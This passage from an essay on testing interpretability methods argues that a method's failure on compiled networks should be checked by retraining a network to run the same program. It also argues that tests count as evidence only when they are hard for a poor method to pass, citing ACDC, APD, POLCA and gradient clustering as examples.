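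Developers could also use this reply to excuse any failure, so they should have to say which unnatural property caused the problem and then test a network without it. For instance, they could train a network to follow the same program, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench, and run the method again. If the method now recovers the algorithm, the compiled weights probably caused the first failure, but if it fails again, the excuse is much weaker. ACDC's perfect recovery with zeros is a check of this kind, whereas the suspicion about APD remains untested.

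Passing a test is stronger evidence for a method the harder it would be for a poor method to pass. The cluster of carries that POLCA found is therefore stronger evidence than a high cosine similarity in two dimensions, or a clean split between addition and division when the two use different tokens.

Passing a test is also evidence only about conditions like those tested. Gradient clustering passed a partial test on inputs that each needed one skill, but most tokens in language seem to need several. A useful next test would use inputs that need two or three skills at once and measure how quickly the method's score falls.
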